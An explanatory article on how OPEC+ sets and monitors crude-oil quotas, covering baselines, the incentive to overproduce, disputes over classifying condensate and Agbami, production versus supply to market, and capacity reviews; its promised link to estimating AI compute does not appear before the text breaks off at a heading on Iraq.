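# Monitoring OPEC production quotas, members' overproduction, and the lessons for estimating AI compute

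## What OPEC quotas are and why members exceed them

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a Vienna-based intergovernmental organisation whose members try to agree on how much crude oil each will produce. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded it in 1960, modelling it on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that rationed output among Texan oil producers. In its first decade, OPEC could do little to ration output because its members did not yet control production on their own territory. They gained that control in the 1970s, and OPEC adopted its first formal production quotas in 1982. It had twelve members in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and eleven after the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left on 1 May 2026.

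Since the Declaration of Cooperation of December 2016, OPEC members have set output jointly with outside producers, of which Russia is by far the largest, in a wider alliance called OPEC+. In late 2025, before the UAE left, the alliance had 22 members and pumped about half the world's oil, according to the Georgian business outlet Commersant.

A quota is the maximum crude output a member has agreed to, in barrels per day (b/d) or million barrels per day (mb/d). OPEC+ calls it "required production", although members may produce less.

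### Baseline minus cut

Ministers usually set a quota by subtracting a cut from a reference level of output, called the baseline. In October 2022, they agreed to cut 2 mb/d from the group's required production of August 2022, according to the decision text published by Shana, the Iranian oil ministry's news service. Argaam's *OPEC+ brings down October output to August levels* lists Saudi Arabia's starting level as 11.004 mb/d, and the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT reported the country's share of the cut as 0.526 mb/d, which left a quota of 10.478 mb/d. The same calculation took Iraq from 4.651 mb/d to 4.431 mb/d.

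Those are still the Saudi and Iraqi quotas in December 2026, although a smaller group of members added two rounds of voluntary cuts in 2023, one of 1.65 mb/d and one of about 2.2 mb/d. The total held back peaked at 5.85 mb/d in March 2025. The group finished reversing both voluntary rounds in September 2026, so only the 2022 cut remains. Russia had the same baseline as Saudi Arabia and took the same cut, but its target is now 9.949 mb/d because OPEC+ later lowered its baseline. A member that wants to pump more can therefore argue for a smaller cut or a higher baseline, and the higher baseline is often more valuable because it carries over into every later cut.

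A quota cut can also lower output by less than its stated size. The Saudi energy minister said in 2022 that the 2 mb/d reduction would remove only about 1.1 mb/d, JPT reported, because several members were already producing below their limits. In the clearest case, Nigeria produced 1.11 mb/d that October against a quota of 1.826 mb/d, according to a survey by S&P Global (2022). It could have accepted a quota cut of 0.5 mb/d without reducing its output.

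### Who has a quota in December 2026

Seven countries have done most of the steering. The alliance as a whole agrees targets for its members, and the seven coordinate voluntary changes on top of these. Their targets, which Interfax's *Seven OPEC+ countries to maintain September oil production quotas in October* (2026) listed and which still apply, are:

| Country | Target (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.478 |
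| Russia | 9.949 |
| Iraq | 4.431 |
| Kuwait | 2.676 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.628 |
| Algeria | 1.007 |
| Oman | 0.841 |
| Total | 31.010 |

Ten more countries have quotas but are outside this inner group. The consultancy Rystad Energy, quoted in Waters's *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, puts the combined target of all seventeen countries at 34.45 mb/d, so the ten share about 3.4 mb/d. Nigeria has the largest quota of the ten, at 1.5 mb/d. Iran, Libya and Venezuela belong to OPEC but are exempt from quotas.

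From April to September 2026 the seven raised their targets every month, by 62,000 b/d each for Saudi Arabia and Russia and by as little as 5,000 b/d for Oman, and then paused the increases. On 29 November they left the targets unchanged again, and delegates said the same targets would hold through the first quarter of 2027 (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). The seven also stopped approving quotas monthly (Kommersant, *Семерка ОПЕК+ прекращает ежемесячное утверждение квот на добычу нефти*, 2026). On 6 December Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, confirmed that the current quotas would remain in effect into the new year (Sputnik, *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year*, 2026).

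Quotas do not currently constrain many of these countries. The war with Iran has disrupted exports from the Gulf, and most Gulf members were still producing below target in the autumn, according to Reuters reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026). Rystad expects the seventeen countries to average about 32.3 mb/d in early 2027, some 2 mb/d under their combined quota. In a more ordinary year, members face pressure to exceed their quotas.

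### Why restraint pays the group and overproduction pays the member

Drivers, airlines and factories cannot quickly do without oil, so in the short run a small change in supply moves the price by a larger percentage. A joint cut is therefore profitable, because the group sells slightly fewer barrels at a noticeably higher price. But everyone who sells oil gets the higher price, whether or not they cut production, and a member that quietly pumps more also receives that price on the extra barrels.

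An invented but realistic example shows the size of the temptation. Suppose the world uses 100 mb/d and the price is $80 a barrel. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targks* (2026) gave a range of $72 to $114 for the months since late February. The group produces 30 mb/d, and one member with a quota of 2.0 mb/d pumps 2.2. World supply rises by 0.2%. Suppose this lowers the price by 1%, to $79.20.

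Before, the member earned 2.0 × $80, or $160 million a day. Now it earns 2.2 × $79.20, or about $174 million, a gain of $14 million a day before costs. The other members still produce 28 mb/d but earn 80 cents less on every barrel, so they lose about $22 million a day. The group as a whole earns about $8 million a day less.

Size changes the calculation a great deal. A member with a quota of q mb/d that adds 0.2 mb/d gains 15.84 − 0.8q million dollars a day under the same assumptions. The first term is what the new barrels fetch, and the second is what the member loses on the barrels it was selling anyway. With some actual quotas put in:

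| Member adding 0.2 mb/d | Quota (mb/d) | Its gain ($ million a day) | Other members' loss ($ million a day) | Its gain per extra barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.841 | 15.2 | 23.3 | $76 |
| Member in the example | 2.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | $71 |
| Iraq | 4.431 | 12.3 | 20.5 | $61 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10.478 | 7.5 | 15.6 | $37 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, since Oman would in practice add less than 0.2 mb/d, which is a quarter of its output. Oman keeps $76 of the $79.20 that each extra barrel sells for, while Saudi Arabia keeps $37 because the extra supply lowers the price of its other ten million barrels. If an extra barrel cost $40 to produce, Saudi Arabia would lose money on it and Oman would still make $36.

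If every member reasons this way and exceeds its quota by 10%, supply rises by 3% and the price falls by 15% to $68. The 2.0 mb/d member then earns about $150 million a day, less than the $160 million it earned when everybody complied. But if it alone returned to its quota, the price would recover only to $68.80 and its revenue would drop to about $138 million. Each member therefore earns more by exceeding its quota, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

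The example leaves out several factors, some of them important. With production costs of $20 a barrel, the 2.0 mb/d member would gain about $10 million a day instead of $14 million. Depletion also reduces the gain, because a barrel sold this year can't be sold in 2040, and a government that expects higher prices later may prefer to wait. A lower price also discourages drilling elsewhere, which pushes the price back up over a year or two, while a higher price after a successful cut encourages competitors outside the group to expand. Finally, the example covers a single period, whereas real members meet repeatedly and can retaliate.

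The assumption about the price needs the most care. If 0.2% more supply lowered the price by only 0.4%, the overproducing member would gain about $15 million a day and the other members would lose about $9 million. Quotas would then cost the group money, because it would earn more by pumping more. Limiting output benefits the group only if extra supply lowers the price enough, which is more likely over a few months than over a decade.

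The political scientist Jeff Colgan raised a more basic objection in Good Authority in 2014, arguing that OPEC rarely influences its members' output at all. In his account, most members pump as fast as they can. Saudi Arabia probably has some power over the price because it keeps spare capacity (output it could add quickly but is holding back), and Kuwait and the UAE may have a little, but they have it as individual countries and OPEC adds nothing. The table above is compatible with this, since a producer that keeps only $37 from an extra $79 barrel, before costs and depletion, has some reason to hold back with or without a quota. Saudi restraint is therefore weak evidence that quotas work. The better test is whether the smaller members also hold back, because an extra barrel is nearly all profit for them.

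### Three reasons for a reported excess

When a published estimate puts a member above its quota, sometimes its government has chosen to break the agreement. Kazakhstan has repeatedly produced above its limits as the expansion of its Tengiz oilfield pushed national output to record levels (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement*). Such overproduction need not be secret. Kazakhstan's government has said many times that it will make up for the excess, and it still owes the group cuts for everything it has overproduced since January 2024.

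A reported excess can also come from a disagreement over what to count. If a country with a quota of 2.0 mb/d pumps 2.1 mb/d and stores 0.15 mb/d of it, it supplies only 1.95 mb/d to the market, which is the amount that affects the price. Whether it has exceeded its quota depends on whether the quota is defined by production or by supply. In 2026 the difference between the two became very large for Saudi Arabia, OPEC's biggest member. OPEC's monthly report showed Saudi production falling by 1.897 mb/d in August, to 6.238 mb/d, but the oil analyst Johnston (2026) pointed out in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)* that this appeared only in a footnote. In the main tables, the combined output of the countries with quotas rose that month. By October the gap had reversed, and Saudi Arabia's own production figure was well above its official "supply to market", according to Johnston (2026) in *OPEC+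 Data Deck (November 2026)*. Similar arguments arise over which liquids count as crude oil.

Measurement error can also make a country appear to exceed its quota, because outsiders can't read the meters on its wells. S&P Global bases its survey on conversations with officials, traders and analysts, together with shipping, satellite and inventory data. Its 2022 figures put the UAE 21,000 b/d over its quota of 3.179 mb/d, an excess of 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from zero using such sources. Gabon was 34,000 b/d over a quota of just 186,000 b/d, so the survey would have to be wrong by about a sixth of the country's output to explain the excess away. Errors can be far larger in wartime. Tankers leaving the Gulf in 2026 have often hidden their movements, and Johnston warns that analysts may discover some of the missing cargoes only later, so early estimates of lost production are best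 treated as an upper limit.

The right response to the same published number can therefore be to put pressure on a government, clarify the rule or improve the data. A member that has deliberately overproduced has a strong incentive to blame the rule or the data.

### What OPEC can do about it

The Texas Railroad Commission's orders had the force of state law, but OPEC has no court to settle a dispute over a member's output and no power to fine anyone. It also decides by consensus, so a member that overproduces has to agree to any action against it. OPEC+ relies on a committee of ministers, the Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee, to review output and compliance, and on members' promises. Rigzone's *OPEC+ Decides to Boost Production Further in August* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which the seven again declared that they intended to compensate in full for any overproduction since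 January 2024.

To police a quota, the members first have to define which liquids count, set each country's baseline and decide whom to exempt. Someone then has to measure output, mostly from outside, and compare it with the quota. If a country is over, the others have to persuade it to offset the excess with later cuts. If it refuses, they have to decide whether to punish it, knowing that the usual punishment, flooding the market with cheap oil, also costs them money.

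## Deciding which liquids count as crude oil

Oil and gas wells produce several kinds of hydrocarbon liquid, but OPEC quotas limit only crude oil. Crude is liquid both in the underground reservoir and at the surface. Condensate is a gas in the reservoir and becomes liquid at the surface. Its lightest components have five carbon atoms per molecule, according to EPRINC's *Condensate Primer* (2015). Processing plants separate natural gas liquids (NGLs) from natural gas. NGLs are mostly ethane, propane and butane, which are lighter than condensate. Extra-heavy oil is so dense and sticky that producers usually have to dilute it or partly refine it before they can export it.

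The industry ranks these liquids by API gravity, a scale on which lighter liquids have higher numbers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the formula in its *Definitions, Sources and Explanatory Notes*:

degrees API = 141.5 ÷ (density relative to water at 60°F) − 131.5

Water has an API gravity of 10 degrees. Oil from Venezuela's Orinoco Belt measures 8 to 10 degrees, according to the trade article *Venezuela bets on heavy crude for long term*, so some of it would sink in water. Oman's main export blend is typically 33.2 degrees. Agbami, a Nigerian grade that has caused years of argument, is about 48 degrees.

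### Where light crude ends and condensate begins

Density alone doesn't separate condensate from light crude, because their densities overlap. A glossary from the oil-services company Schlumberger, quoted in S&P Global (2020), puts condensate at 50 to 120 degrees, while S&P Global (2025) gave a typical range of 45 to 70. Agbami falls within only the second range. Some analysts instead call a liquid condensate only if it comes from a gas field. The classification can also depend on which equipment separates the liquid from the gas. Liquid that drops out in a separator near the well is lease condensate, but if similar liquid stays in the gas as far as a processing plant, statisticians call it plant condensate and count it as an NGL.

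The EIA's glossary described lease condensate as a natural gas liquid until the agency's proposals (EIA, 2013) moved it into the crude stream, where most of it ends up. The label could be worth a lot of money. According to a Reuters column (2014), US export rules at the time treated lease condensate as crude, which companies could normally sell only to Canada, but let them ship liquefied refinery gases abroad.

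EIA crude figures include lease condensate but OPEC quotas exclude it, so anyone who compares the two may find overproduction where there is none. OPEC's practice is unusual, and the newsletter MEES called it a "blind spot". As one of the six bodies behind the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), OPEC helped to write a definition of crude that includes lease condensate. Most OPEC members still leave condensate out of their reports, according to JODI's *What is crude oil?*.

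OPEC's first quotas, in 1982, covered crude but not condensate, a lighter liquid, and by the late 1980s some members were trying to pass off part of their output as condensate (Yablokova, *Russia to raise condensate issue in Vienna*, 2019). OPEC called a committee of technical experts for October 1988. Ministers settled the dispute, which mainly concerned Venezuela, in Vienna in late 1989 (MEES, *Venezuela and the Condensate Settlement*, 1989). OPEC's definition relied mainly on API gravity and the ratio of gas to liquids in the production stream, along with various other tests, but it did not prevent the argument over Agbami.

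### Nigeria's Agbami and Akpo fields

Agbami and Akpo are deepwater fields off Nigeria that produce very similar liquids. Total, which operates Akpo, has consistently called it a gas and condensate field. Chevron, which operates Agbami, markets that field's output as light, sweet crude. Nigeria's oil ministry says Agbami's output is condensate too, and cites laboratory analysis of how the reservoir fluid responds to pressure and temperature.

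The secondary sources, the outside agencies and firms whose estimates OPEC averages to judge each member's output, also disagreed. According to *OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018), the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents mainly oil-importing countries, began counting both fields as condensate in 2016, while the publisher Energy Intelligence still included such output in its Nigerian total. By 2020, three of the six secondary sources counted Agbami as crude and three did not.

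That year the choice decided whether Nigeria was complying. It had promised to cut 0.417 mb/d from a baseline of 1.829, which left a quota of 1.412. S&P Global estimated its July output at 1.56 mb/d, including about 0.16 from Agbami. OPEC+ measures compliance, which it calls conformity, by dividing the cut a country has delivered by the cut it promised:

| Treatment of Agbami | Baseline (mb/d) | Counted output (mb/d) | Cut delivered (mb/d) | Conformity |
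|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sources count it as crude | 1.829 | 1.56 | 0.269 | 65% |
| Three of the six do | 1.829 | 1.48 | 0.349 | 84% |
| None does | 1.829 | 1.40 | 0.429 | 103% |
| None does, and the baseline excludes it too | 1.669 | 1.40 | 0.269 | 65% |

Nigeria's actual production is the same in every row. S&P Global calculated the 65% and 103% figures. The 84% figure assumes that the six sources disagreed only about Agbami. The last row assumes that the original baseline included 0.16 mb/d from the field, and the improvement disappears. Reclassifying a field therefore helps a member only if its baseline stays the same.

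In 2019, Nigeria also looked into classifying a newer grade, Egina, as condensate. Egina has an API gravity of 27.4 degrees, so it is heavier than Oman's export blend. The state oil company now lists it as crude.

Agbami's output had declined by June 2025, but its classification still determined whether Nigeria was over its quota. S&P Global, which counts Agbami as crude, put Nigerian output at 1.55 mb/d, or 50,000 b/d over quota. The Nigerian regulator NUPRC (2026) lists Agbami as condensate, and its monthly totals show that the field produced about 75,000 b/d that month. Excluding Agbami, Nigeria was about 25,000 b/d under quota. In July the oil minister, Heineken Lokpobiri, told S&P Global that further growth would not break the quota because the additional volume would be condensate. S&P Global understood that the fields he was relying on for that growth produce crude.

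### Blends and imported diluent

Even when everyone agrees on which liquids count as crude, a tanker can carry a mixture of liquids inside and outside the quota. Oman produced 761,900 b/d of crude in February 2024, just above its quota, along with 232,500 b/d of condensate, according to S&P Global's *Oman crude exports get lighter with growing condensate production* (2024). It exported 904,500 b/d of its crude blend, 142,600 b/d more than its entire crude production. Unless that extra oil came out of storage, it was condensate. Compared with a year earlier, Oman was producing about 74,000 b/d less crude, as OPEC+ had tightened the quotas, but exporting 59,500 b/d more of the blend. Refiners could detect the condensate from the blend's API gravity, which some of them measured at 35 degrees. Tanker trackers usually assume that a cargo is crude, so they can easily count the condensate in such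 shipments as crude.

Venezuela's exports include liquid from other countries. Reuters' *Venezuela resumes exports of diluted crude oil after 15-month pause* (2026) reported that Chevron shipped 500,000 barrels of "diluted crude oil", a mixture of Orinoco extra-heavy crude and imported heavy naphtha, in March 2026. Argus' *Venezuela looks to lighten up its crude* (2026) reported that the United States has supplied Venezuela with about 75,000 b/d of diluent this year, against total Venezuelan output of 1.2 mb/d. Inferring production from exports without subtracting the diluent could overstate production by about 6%.

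Venezuela's state oil company, PdV, once imported a cargo of Nigerian Agbami to dilute its extra-heavy oil, according to Argus. An agency that counted Agbami as crude and estimated production from exports could have counted those barrels twice, once in Nigeria and again in Venezuela. PdV has also used Iranian condensate, which would not count toward a quota in Iran but leaves Venezuela as part of a crude blend. Diluent also makes the extra-heavy oil exportable, so using more of it can raise real production as well as inflate the statistics.

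OPEC has not always counted the Orinoco oil itself. The National's *Venezuelan crude will not help climate-change agenda* (2010) described extra-heavy crude as "unconventional" and outside the quota agreement. After the OPEC deal of late 2016, Venezuela's oil minister said it left out about 500,000 b/d of the country's heavy oil, Energy Bulletin reported. That is nearly a quarter of the 2.067 mb/d reference level from which Venezuela agreed to cut. Ministers would have to decide whether to count this oil before giving Venezuela a quota again.

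### Russia's condensate exclusion

For its first three years, OPEC+ limited only crude for OPEC members, but limited crude and condensate together for Russia and the other non-OPEC producers. On 6 December 2019 it removed condensate from the non-OPEC producers' figures, starting with the cuts that began in January 2020 (Shana, *5 OPEC Decision in 177th Meeting*, 2019).

Estimates of how much Russian oil this exempted varied. Alexander Novak, then energy minister, told TASS the day before the decision that Russia had produced about 760,000 b/d of condensate in October 2018, the reference month. He later gave a figure of 795,000 b/d, alongside 10.626 mb/d of crude, according to Bloomberg's *How Russia Aims to Show OPEC+ Compliance This Quarter*. Yablokova had calculated a higher range for all of 2018, 885,000 to 1 million b/d, from Novak's remark that condensate made up 7–8% of output. Much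 of the gap comes from the rate used to convert tonnes into barrels. Yablokova used 8.3 barrels per tonne. At about 7.3, the rate implied by the Russian totals in Interfax (2026), the same tonnage comes to 780,000–890,000 b/d.

Novak argued that Russia was only asking for the treatment OPEC members already had. New gas fields produce condensate, so Russia's total output was rising even when its companies held back crude. Novak said the condensate hardly affected the world market because Russia used most of it at home. Russia exported only 1.75 million tonnes in 2018, about 4% of its condensate output, although some more went abroad mixed with crude in pipelines.

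The change immediately brought Russia into compliance. In December 2019 its crude output was 234,000 b/d below the October 2018 level, a deeper cut than it had promised. If condensate had still counted, its output would have been 72,000 b/d above target. Novak denied that this was a loophole and said that Russia could calculate its output "field by field, crude variety by crude variety", Gulf Times reported. Outsiders had to estimate it, because the detailed official data combined the two liquids. In August 2020, for example, Hart Energy subtracted the 700,000 to 800,000 b/d of condensate that Russia usually produced from its total of 9.8 mb/d, which left an uncertainty of at least 100,000 b/d.

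Russia has since stopped disclosing production data. Interfax's *Saudi Arabia produces more oil than Russia in 2025* (2026) estimated Russia's 2025 condensate output at about 61 million tonnes, or roughly 1.2 mb/d, by subtracting OPEC's estimate of Russian crude from Novak's forecast for total output. Condensate may well have grown that much. But this method also counts any crude that the secondary sources missed as condensate, so we can't tell from the figure whether Russia kept to its quota.

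### Is the exclusion a loophole?

The best argument for leaving condensate out is that a country cutting condensate would usually have to cut gas as well, which its power stations and liquefied natural gas customers need. Condensate also has a somewhat different market from crude. EPRINC explains that refining it yields a mix of products that can be worth more to petrochemical producers and fuel blenders.

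The argument against leaving other liquids out of the quotas is that they have become too large a part of OPEC's output to ignore. Between 1980 and 2016, OPEC's crude production rose by 31%, while its output of NGLs rose almost sixfold, from 1.0 to 5.8 mb/d, according to the Reuters analyst Kemp. Liquids outside the quotas made up 17% of OPEC's output in 2024 (MEES (2025)). Qatar, a member until 2019, was an extreme case. Only 0.6 mb/d of the 1.9 mb/d of liquids it produced in 2017 was crude, according to CSIS's *Qatar Leaves OPEC*, so its quota covered less than a third of its liquids output.

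Oman's condensate output rose from 130,000 b/d in 2019 to 189,000 in 2020, the first year of the exemption, and reached 234,000 in 2024. MEES attributes increases in Russia and Oman to the new rule. Oman was also expanding its gas production, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. A 45% jump in a year when oil demand collapsed suggests that some crude was relabelled as condensate, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish relabelled crude from new condensate.

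The connection to gas is a good reason not to demand cuts in condensate, but it hardly justifies leaving condensate unmeasured, since members could report it field by field and ministers could allow for its growth when they set crude quotas. The connection also gives little support to Nigeria's case, because traders say that Agbami is not a gas condensate field.

### Oil produced or oil supplied

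Even when members agree on which liquids are crude oil, they can disagree about whether to count the oil when it is produced or when it is marketed. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Saudi Arabia increased production sharply. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) put its output at 9.80 mb/d, 0.43 mb/d above its target of 9.37 mb/d. The Saudi energy ministry replied that the kingdom had complied fully, because it had marketed only 9.352 mb/d and stored the rest (The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia complying fully with voluntary OPEC+ target, energy ministry says*).

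Saudi officials asked the secondary sources to submit this lower figure, "supply to market", instead of production, according to Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025). Supply to market counts the crude that a country sells or consumes at home, but not movements in and out of storage. Argus published production estimates anyway, as did S&P Global's *Saudi Arabia drives 600,000 b/d increase in OPEC+ June crude output* (2025). OPEC's own report used a figure close to the Saudi one, according to S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels* (2025).

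| Figure for June 2025 | mb/d | Against the 9.37 target |
|---|---|---|
| Production, IEA | 9.80 | +0.43 |
| Production, reported by Saudi Arabia | 9.75 | +0.38 |
| Production, Argus | 9.75 | +0.38 |
| Production, S&P Global | 9.54 | +0.17 |
| OPEC's published figure | 9.36 | −0.01 |
| Marketed supply, Saudi energy ministry | 9.352 | −0.02 |

The IEA's and Saudi Arabia's figures for Saudi production differed by only 50,000 b/d. The remaining gap of about 400,000 b/d came from their choice of different measures. S&P Global disagreed about production itself, and its estimate was 210,000 b/d lower than what Saudi Arabia reported.

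Export data would not have resolved the dispute either. The IEA found that Saudi Arabia had exported 70% of the additional oil, according to EnterpriseAM's *IEA, Energy Ministry tell different tales on June oil output*. The ministry argued that oil sent to storage abroad had not reached the market. Someone tracking tankers can see the oil leave, but can't tell from the tankers' movements whether anyone has bought it.

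People familiar with the figures told Argus that Saudi commitments are based on supply to market, but according to Kemp, OPEC has defined its quotas by output from the start. Supply to market is, however, the amount that affects the price. It can also put a member in a worse position than output would, as in June 2018, when Saudi Arabia supplied 10.579 mb/d to the market, more than it produced, apparently because it was selling from storage (E&P).

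A country can hide overproduction by switching between reporting its production and reporting its supply. Suppose it stores 0.4 mb/d throughout June, about 12 million barrels, and reports its supply, which excludes oil put into storage. When it later sells those barrels, it reports its production, which excludes oil taken out of storage. Its reported figure is within quota in both months, and the 12 million barrels never count against its quota.

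Kemp would set quotas on exports instead of production. Outsiders can estimate exports from ship-tracking data, whereas wellhead output is, in Kemp's words, "neither verifiable nor particularly relevant". Venezuela asked for something similar in 1996, when it used about 378,000 b/d of liquids at home and had a quota of 2.359 million b/d, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuela* (1996). An export quota would favour countries with large domestic markets. It would also have to include refined products, because otherwise a member could refine more crude at home and export the petrol.

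### What a workable definition needs

A quota has to define crude oil in a way that outsiders can check. A list of named fields and export grades, each with an agreed label, would work better than a density threshold, because buyers and port agents can usually identify a cargo of a grade such as Agbami but can't test the fluid in its reservoir. Members would also have to publish how much of each liquid goes into a blend.

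Ministers also need to set the rule before they know which members it will favour. Saudi Arabia briefed the secondary sources on its June 2025 figures in July, when everyone could already work out which measure put it over its target.

Every measurer then has to apply the rule in the same way to both the baseline and current output. This consistency can matter more than classifying a liquid correctly by its chemistry. In the Agbami figures, conformity is 65% whether the field is included in both numbers or in neither, provided that its output is steady. If its output is declining, the classification does affect conformity. Agbami's output fell from about 160,000 b/d in July 2020 to 75,000 b/d in June 2025, so counting it as crude would credit Nigeria with a cut of 85,000 b/d that nobody decided to make.

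## Setting baselines from production capacity

An OPEC member's quota is its baseline minus a cut, so its government gains by overstating production capacity while ministers are setting quotas and by understating output once the quotas apply. Loaded tankers and full storage tanks can be evidence of understated output, but there is much less evidence of overstated capacity, because a country that keeps to its quota never has to produce at full capacity.

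Suppose two countries can each produce 2.0 mb/d, and both promise to cut 10% from their baselines. One declares its true capacity, gets a quota of 1.8 mb/d and shuts in 0.2 mb/d. The other declares 2.3 mb/d and gets a quota of 2.07 mb/d. The second country can produce at full capacity and still report a cut of 0.3 mb/d. It promised a cut of only 0.23 mb/d, so its reported conformity is 130%.

Ministers can avoid having to estimate capacity by taking baselines from past output, which the secondary sources have already estimated. OPEC+ did so in 2020, when it used October 2018 as the reference month for most members. But a government that expects this has a reason to raise production during the reference month. The method also favours past overproducers, whose excess becomes part of their baseline, and it penalises countries that have opened new fields since. Capacity is a fairer basis in these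 respects, but using it requires someone to estimate how much more each country could produce than it does now.

### Spare capacity as a bargaining tool

A government can also build the capacity instead of just claiming it. *On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) models OPEC as a cartel that allocates quotas by a rule and lets each member choose how much capacity to build. In the model, a member that wants to sell more oil can either build spare capacity and use it to bargain for a larger quota, or exceed its existing quota and risk punishment.

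A simple allocation rule, not taken from their paper, shows why the bargaining option is attractive. Suppose ministers share out a total in proportion to capacity:

quota = group total × (member's capacity ÷ group's capacity)

If a group with 36 mb/d of capacity divides a total of 30 mb/d in proportion to capacity, a member with 3 mb/d of capacity gets a quota of 2.5 mb/d. If only that member adds 0.6 mb/d of capacity, its quota rises to 2.95 mb/d, and the other members together lose the 0.45 mb/d it gains. A member with 12 mb/d of capacity would gain only 0.33 mb/d from the same addition. New capacity lowers the quota per barrel of capacity for every member, including the one that adds it, and this takes more from a member that already has a lot of capacity. Small members therefore gain more quota than large ones from the same addition.

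But if every member expands its capacity by 20%, all the quotas stay the same. The members have paid for another 7.2 mb/d of capacity that none of them may use. A rule that rewards capacity therefore also makes it easier for members to exceed their quotas. The small member, for example, could now exceed its quota by 1.1 mb/d, up from 0.5.

Ghoddusi and colleagues tested their model on quarterly data from 1995 to 2007 and found the evidence consistent with capacity limits restraining members in good times and the quota system restraining them in bad times. When demand is strong, ministers can set generous quotas and most members are already producing about as much as they can, so they have little spare capacity to overproduce. When demand falls and ministers cut quotas, members have idle wells, and only the agreement and the fear of punishment keep them from producing more.

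The good-times result is weak evidence for this model, since a country producing at full capacity can't overproduce under any theory. The bad-times result is more informative, because it suggests that quotas have some effect when members could ignore them. It is also evidence against Colgan's view that most members pump as fast as they can. But the data end nine years before OPEC+ began and come from a period when OPEC had no independent estimate of anyone's capacity. *A Non-Linear Analysis of the Nature of Quota Violations* (Sayadi and Rajabzadeh, 2021) reports that Ghoddusi and colleagues found larger proportional violations among small members, which fits the incentives in the examples above and in the earlier table of gains from overproduction.

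### Earlier fights over baselines

In the 1980s, governments argued over capacity and also over reserves, the oil they could eventually recover from the ground. According to Sayadi and Rajabzadeh, OPEC considered eight criteria for sharing out quotas in 1986. One was "volume of stocks", which probably means reserves. Others included production, domestic consumption, production costs, dependence on oil exports, population and foreign debt.

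During these years several members announced large increases in their reserves. Kuwait raised its figure from about 67 billion barrels to 93 billion in 1984. The UAE, Iran, Iraq and Venezuela followed, and in 1988 Saudi Arabia raised its figure from about 170 billion to 255 billion. None had reported discoveries on anything like that scale.

The increases in declared reserves could have innocent explanations. Foreign companies had run most of these fields until the 1970s and tended to estimate reserves cautiously. After the governments took over, their engineers could reasonably include oil that the companies had left out, and better recovery methods raised the share of oil they expected to extract. These explanations account for an increase more easily than they account for its timing, or for why Kuwait's declared reserves barely changed through the 1990s although it was pumping hundreds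 of millions of barrels a year. The quota talks probably encouraged governments to announce high figures, but we can't infer from that how much of the declared oil didn't exist.

By 2021, members were arguing about capacity. The UAE's baseline was 3.168 mb/d, its output in October 2018, and it had invested heavily since then. In July it blocked an extension of the OPEC+ agreement and asked for a baseline of 3.8 mb/d. It got 3.5 mb/d, starting in May 2022. To secure the deal, ministers also promised baseline increases of 0.5 mb/d each to Saudi Arabia and Russia and 0.15 mb/d each to Iraq and Kuwait. The five increases totaled 1.63 mb/d, of which the UAE received about 0.33 mb/d.

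Angola's oil fields were declining. In June 2023, OPEC+ asked three consultancies to assess what Angola, Nigeria and Congo could produce. That November it gave Angola a target of 1.11 mb/d for 2024, while Angola wanted 1.18. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024. It was producing only about 1.1 mb/d, so the lower target would hardly have reduced its output. The target still mattered because it was a public judgement of the country's prospects when the government was trying to attract investors, and because Angola would have needed a higher one if new projects had succeeded. Nigeria stayed in OPEC after the same assessment gave it a target of 1.5 mb/d, which was higher than its provisional one.

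### The capacity review approved in 2025

OPEC+ then decided to assess every member. In May 2025 ministers told the OPEC Secretariat to design a method, and on 30 November they approved it as a reference for the 2027 baselines, according to OPEC's communiqué (2025). Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the details.

The review measures maximum sustainable production capacity (MSC), the average level of crude production a country could reach within 90 days and then keep up for a full year, with planned maintenance included. The 90-day limit excludes fields that are planned but not yet developed. The one-year requirement excludes short bursts of production that would damage the reservoir or depend on postponing repairs.

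Sanctions prevented OPEC+ from using one assessor for everybody:

| Country | Assessor | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most members | A US consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton | MSC |
| Russia and Venezuela | A consultancy from outside the United States | MSC |
| Iran | The secondary sources | Average output in August, September and October 2026 |

The capacity assessment was due to run from January to September 2026. Members can then have their capacity reassessed every year, starting in March, so the round for 2028 begins in March 2027. Once the assessors have finished, ministers still have to turn capacity into baselines and decide how much to cut from them.

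Unlike the others, Iran's figure records what the country produced during three months of war. Because Iran was under sanctions and attack, that may be far below what it could produce in peacetime. Countries usually want the secondary sources to report low output, because those estimates are used to check their compliance, but for those three months Iran had a reason to want the estimates as high as possible.

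The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning exploration and production. He pointed out that the assessments would take planned drilling and new projects into account. Including these plans answers the UAE's 2021 complaint that old baselines ignored new investment. It also creates the incentive in the Ghoddusi model. And it brings back some of the uncertainty that the 90-day limit was supposed to remove, because the assessors have to judge whether a project will start on time.

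A small change in the definition of capacity can affect estimates as much as new wells do. EIA (2025) described how the agency revised its estimates of OPEC capacity in December 2025, using new definitions and more recent information, which raised its figure for 2025 by an average of 0.37 mb/d. The EIA makes independent estimates partly because members' annual reports, the trade press and embassies define capacity inconsistently. A common definition was therefore an improvement, regardless of whether members agreed with the results.

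### Iraq disputes its figure

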